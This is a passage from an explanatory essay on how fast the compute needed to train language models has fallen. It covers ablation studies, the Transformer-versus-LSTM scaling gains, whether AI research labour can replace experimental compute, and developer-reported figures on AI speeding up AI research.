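where k is the benefit of more compute, b is the quality of the algorithms, and the logarithm is natural. Within a family b stays the same, so the differences between its models reveal k. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. For C to stay the same while b rises by 0.297, log F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. Compute therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, which is about 6 times a year.

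This result involves dividing by k, so it changes a lot with the estimate of k. Using k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and using k from Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

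A rough check supports the paper's central estimate. On the paper's scale, the best models gained 0.55 points a year. If algorithms supplied 0.297 points of that, the other 0.253 implies that training compute grew by a factor of e^(0.253/0.168), or about 4.5, each year, which is close to what others have measured directly.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Matching an existing model is easier than beating it, because a developer can copy published methods and train on the existing model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the speed of this catch-up by fitting a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached their level of capability with the least training compute. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

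The difference from the older estimate of 3 comes partly from what the two analyses count. The 2024 estimate mostly covers *pre-training*, in which the model learns from a huge collection of text, while MIRI's includes *post-training*, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Distillation also complicates the comparison, because the follower's total excludes the compute that trained the leader, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their date instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose from 6 to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

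In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter thought 16 to 26 times per year was a reasonable or slightly high estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls, but that it overstated algorithmic progress. A developer who is catching up can tune a small model to do well on known benchmarks without matching a larger model's other abilities.

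| What researchers measured | Reduction in compute per year |
|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Language models, mostly pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Most capable models, benchmark scale | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| Best algorithms for their date, benchmark scale | About 9 times (range 3 to 40) |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

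*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree more closely, with halving times of six to eight months. One is the 2024 estimate, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third is calculated from falling prices after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. These methods measure different things, so their results could agree by chance.

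Better data may also account for much of the gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for training falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing doubtful statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that most of the progress might come from better data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a fall of only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. This matters for premise 4, that efficient methods are usually simple, because a carefully filtered collection of text can save a lot of compute but is closer to what Hanson called content than to a short algorithm.

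### Chips, spending and total training compute

Gundlach and colleagues measure hardware progress by Moore's law, which gives a 32-fold improvement over ten years, or 1.4 times a year. Moore's law is a rough stand-in for price-performance because it describes transistor counts, not operations per dollar. Yudkowsky's doubling times of one to three years give a similar range, 1.3 to 2 times a year. A threefold yearly gain from algorithms is well above both estimates.

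Training compute has grown much faster than chips have improved. For notable models, it has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. If better chips account for a factor of 1.4, the remaining factor of 2.9 came from developers buying more chips and using them for longer.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) multiply the separate yearly growth factors for hardware, for algorithms and data, and for investment to get the growth in *effective compute*. With the figures above and a threefold gain from algorithms, effective compute grows by 1.4 × 3 × 2.9, or about 12-fold a year. For a developer with a constant budget, only the first two factors apply, so growth is about fourfold a year. Fogelson and colleagues show that the constant-budget developer still catches up eventually if the score has a maximum, such as 100 percent on a benchmark. On a measure without a maximum,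 the gap can grow forever.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures cover more than training, but they show how quickly a rich developer can match a three- or fourfold algorithmic gain by spending more.

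How strongly these figures support premise 5, that algorithms can gain more than hardware, depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is used. By the older estimate, a threefold gain per year, training algorithms have improved faster than chips but not faster than total training compute has grown. By the newer estimate, a sixfold gain per year, they have outpaced both, although the estimate's range is too wide to be sure of either comparison.

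### Testing the improvements separately

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a small, 3.6-million-parameter *Transformer*, a network design from 2017 that underlies nearly all current language models. They then ran *ablations*, tests in which they replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

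| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies) | 1.17 times |
| Newer way of representing word order | 1.44 times |
| Different schedule for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05 times |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |

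None of these changes is worth a doubling of hardware. Forecasters often multiply such gains, so the researchers also tested the changes in combination. They built a 2017-style Transformer by reverting four components at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. When they compared the modern Transformer with the design that came before it, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

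They explain this with an analogy. A modern car fitted with a Ford Model T engine may run worse than the original Model T, because the parts don't fit together. Testing each old part this way would exaggerate how much each new part contributed. The exact shortfall is uncertain, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the two measured gains to 2.7 and 5.9, but both are still below the predictions. The result is also a reason for caution about other totals that come from multiplication, such as Bixby's million-fold gain in integer programming.

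For changes the researchers could not easily test, published estimates give a factor of about 2 for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these by the gains from the tested changes gives a 76-fold total gain, while the 2024 estimate is about 290 times larger.

### A gain that grows with compute

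Gundlach and colleagues then looked for improvements that help more in larger training runs. They compared Transformers with *long short-term memory* networks (LSTMs), a leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at any earlier word directly. They trained both kinds at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers.

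For each kind, they fitted the curve

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

where C is the training compute. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017-style Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the changes since 2017 reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every size. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so its loss falls more slowly as compute grows and the Transformer's advantage keeps increasing.

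To see how much, take a 2017-style Transformer trained with 10¹⁶ operations. Its loss is 1.9 + 2.82. An LSTM reaches the same loss when 39.7 / C^0.067 equals 2.82, which happens at about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The compute-equivalent gain is about 14. The same calculation at larger budgets gives:

| Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
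| 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's budget roughly doubles the gain, without anybody improving the Transformer.

The table fixes the Transformer's compute. Fixing the LSTM's compute instead gives a much smaller gain from the same curves. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10²² operations as a typical 2023 budget. The gain is about 1,400 if the Transformer's compute is fixed at that budget, and about 230 if the LSTM's is. Their totals for 2023 are consistent with fixing the Transformer's compute.

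The other scale-dependent change is in how to divide extra compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into the network. With 100 times more compute, their rule makes the network 29 times larger but uses only 3.5 times more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, so each would increase roughly tenfold. They demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without training new models, that switching to Hoffmann's rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget.

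Their reconstruction of the whole gain at that budget is

352 (LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's rule) × 3.7 (Hoffmann's rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The researchers calculate each share from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,300 times, which is 88 percent of the total gain of 3,360 times on a logarithmic scale. The Transformer alone accounts for 72 percent. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, and they suggest that better data, better tokenization or many small improvements could explain the difference.

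A graph can show steady yearly algorithmic progress even when only the amount of compute has changed. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that are identical in design but get more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

The comparison with chips also depends on the amount of training compute. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain from algorithms may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over a decade. At the 2023 level of compute, the gain from algorithms is in the thousands. Similarly, in chess, hardware gains were larger at the playing strength of the 1990s, and software gains were larger at modern strength.

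The Transformer's large share gives premise 4 some support, since one idea that can be written as a short program produced most of the reconstructed gain. But even a sudden discovery may bring its gains gradually. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer reduced the compute needed about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, and the saving grew to a thousandfold as developers bought more compute.

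### Extrapolating from small networks

The experiments covered budgets of roughly 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the curves by about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents have large effects. If the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. If the coefficient A were held fixed instead, the gain would range from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range is too pessimistic, because holding A fixed also changes losses that the researchers measured directly. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

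Although the curves fit the measurements very closely, better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Developers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a 2025 study found that, with the right settings, plain gradient descent and Adam differ only slightly for training Transformers. Researchers had long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse.

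The 2024 study estimated that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 60-fold gain, and Jack Sanderson and colleagues put it at 20 to 50 times for budgets around 10¹⁹ operations. The 77-fold figure for 2017 is a little above both earlier estimates, so the extrapolation could be somewhat too steep. Nobody has tested this by training an LSTM with a modern budget.

The reconstruction also stops at 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that reasoning gave a gain equivalent to about ten times more pre-training compute, although it makes the models more expensive to run.

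Researchers can also underestimate techniques whose gains depend on scale. A technique that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 14 on a small network and 1,300 on a large one looks much less impressive if they first test it on the small one. Some techniques might even make small networks worse. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article by a member of Sanderson's team, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that continues, finding better algorithms will require more hardware, as Hanson suggested.

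### Researchers and experiments

AI systems could soon supply far more research labour than people do. Whether algorithms could then improve faster than hardware depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Extra researchers might design better experiments, choose more carefully which ones to run, or learn the same thing from smaller models. But they might instead produce more ideas than the available chips can test.

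Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in research, which economists call the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Suppose labour and compute carry equal weight, and AI increases labour 100-fold while compute stays the same. In their model, research output rises 35-fold if σ is 2.58, but only about twofold if σ is 0.5, and in that case even unlimited labour could not more than double it. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing.

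Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Measuring raw compute gives σ = 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at nearly full size became more expensive relative to wages. Counting such experiments instead of raw compute gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

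The data are too limited to show which version is right, with only 27 observations, one per company and year. From a single report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used one third as much for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated instead that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would.

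The two values lead to opposite forecasts. If labour can replace compute, AI could speed up its own improvement on a fixed stock of chips, as long as new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If labour cannot replace compute, this would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then also have produced explosive progress.

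Later theoretical work has not closed this gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI could take over research tasks from people by becoming able to do more kinds of task and by doing more work per chip. The model leaves out limits on experimental compute by design, so it cannot show whether those limits would stop the process.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A rapid increase in AI labour therefore comes partly from hardware, even if all of that labour goes into improving algorithms.

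### Algorithms designed for growing budgets

Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that algorithmic progress would slow down if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas for capability C, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 1,000. Under the first formula, capability rises 100-fold, from 1,000 to 100,000. Under the second, it rises tenfold to 10,000 and then stops, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms.

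They accept that the first formula is wrong about past progress, but suggest that the second might not describe future progress. Developers expected more compute every year, so they looked for algorithms that work well with a lot of it. If compute stopped growing, or if an AI had to improve itself on a fixed set of chips, researchers might try to get more out of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do.

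This explanation fits the history of chess programs and SAT solvers, whose developers tuned them for the machines of their day. It is harder to test for neural networks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That averages a factor of about 2.5 a year for a fixed result that is modest by current standards. Large gains are therefore possible without moving to larger models. But GPT-2 needed far more compute than Gundlach and colleagues' smallest runs, and a figure based on training time may include gains from better use of the same chips. The estimate also does not show that algorithms for small compute budgets could improve as fast as those for large ones have.

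AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. Programs can quickly check whether a kernel runs faster, but checking whether a new network design is better may take a large training run. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI improves only one, total compute can fall by at most half. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce spurts of growth that stall until AI can help with the remaining parts.

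### Measuring AI's contribution to research

AI developers have published several figures on how much their own systems help, which Cunningham and colleagues collected:

- Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that its Claude models had made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
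- When Anthropic compared research decisions by its Mythos Preview model with those of human researchers, the model did better 64 percent of the time. The figure for its 2025 models was 50 percent.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how quickly better algorithms appear. Engineers can misjudge their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR experiment, published in 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers slower. More lines of code do not necessarily mean better code. OpenAI's figure measures the share of compute used for AI coding, which can easily grow 100-fold if it starts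 near zero.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* examines contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, without relying on a developer's own account. The share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 percent a year later. This suggests that AI is helping, but writing more code for a software product is different from finding a more efficient way to train a network.

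Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold estimate to ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale. Each additional point on this index takes about 15 percent more effective compute. They also assumed that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually brings the same percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency, because both have grown roughly threefold a year. To sustain the acceleration, each additional point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

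Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold rise in productivity over that span is 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold, which would have required a ninefold rise. The true gain per point is probably lower still, because labour is only one input to research and the fourfold estimate is generous. But the effect of each point appears to be increasing, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current strength of the feedback.

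METR has tested more directly whether AI agents can replace human algorithm researchers. In a July 2026 study that Cunningham also worked on, agents tried to speed up nanoGPT training, which volunteers had already optimised heavily. Interviews with the volunteers suggested that each further 1 percent of speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, including the cost of experiments. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about what newer systems or a different approach could achieve. They are consistent with the results from SATLUTION, whose solvers improved fastest in the first few rounds and still needed human ideas later.
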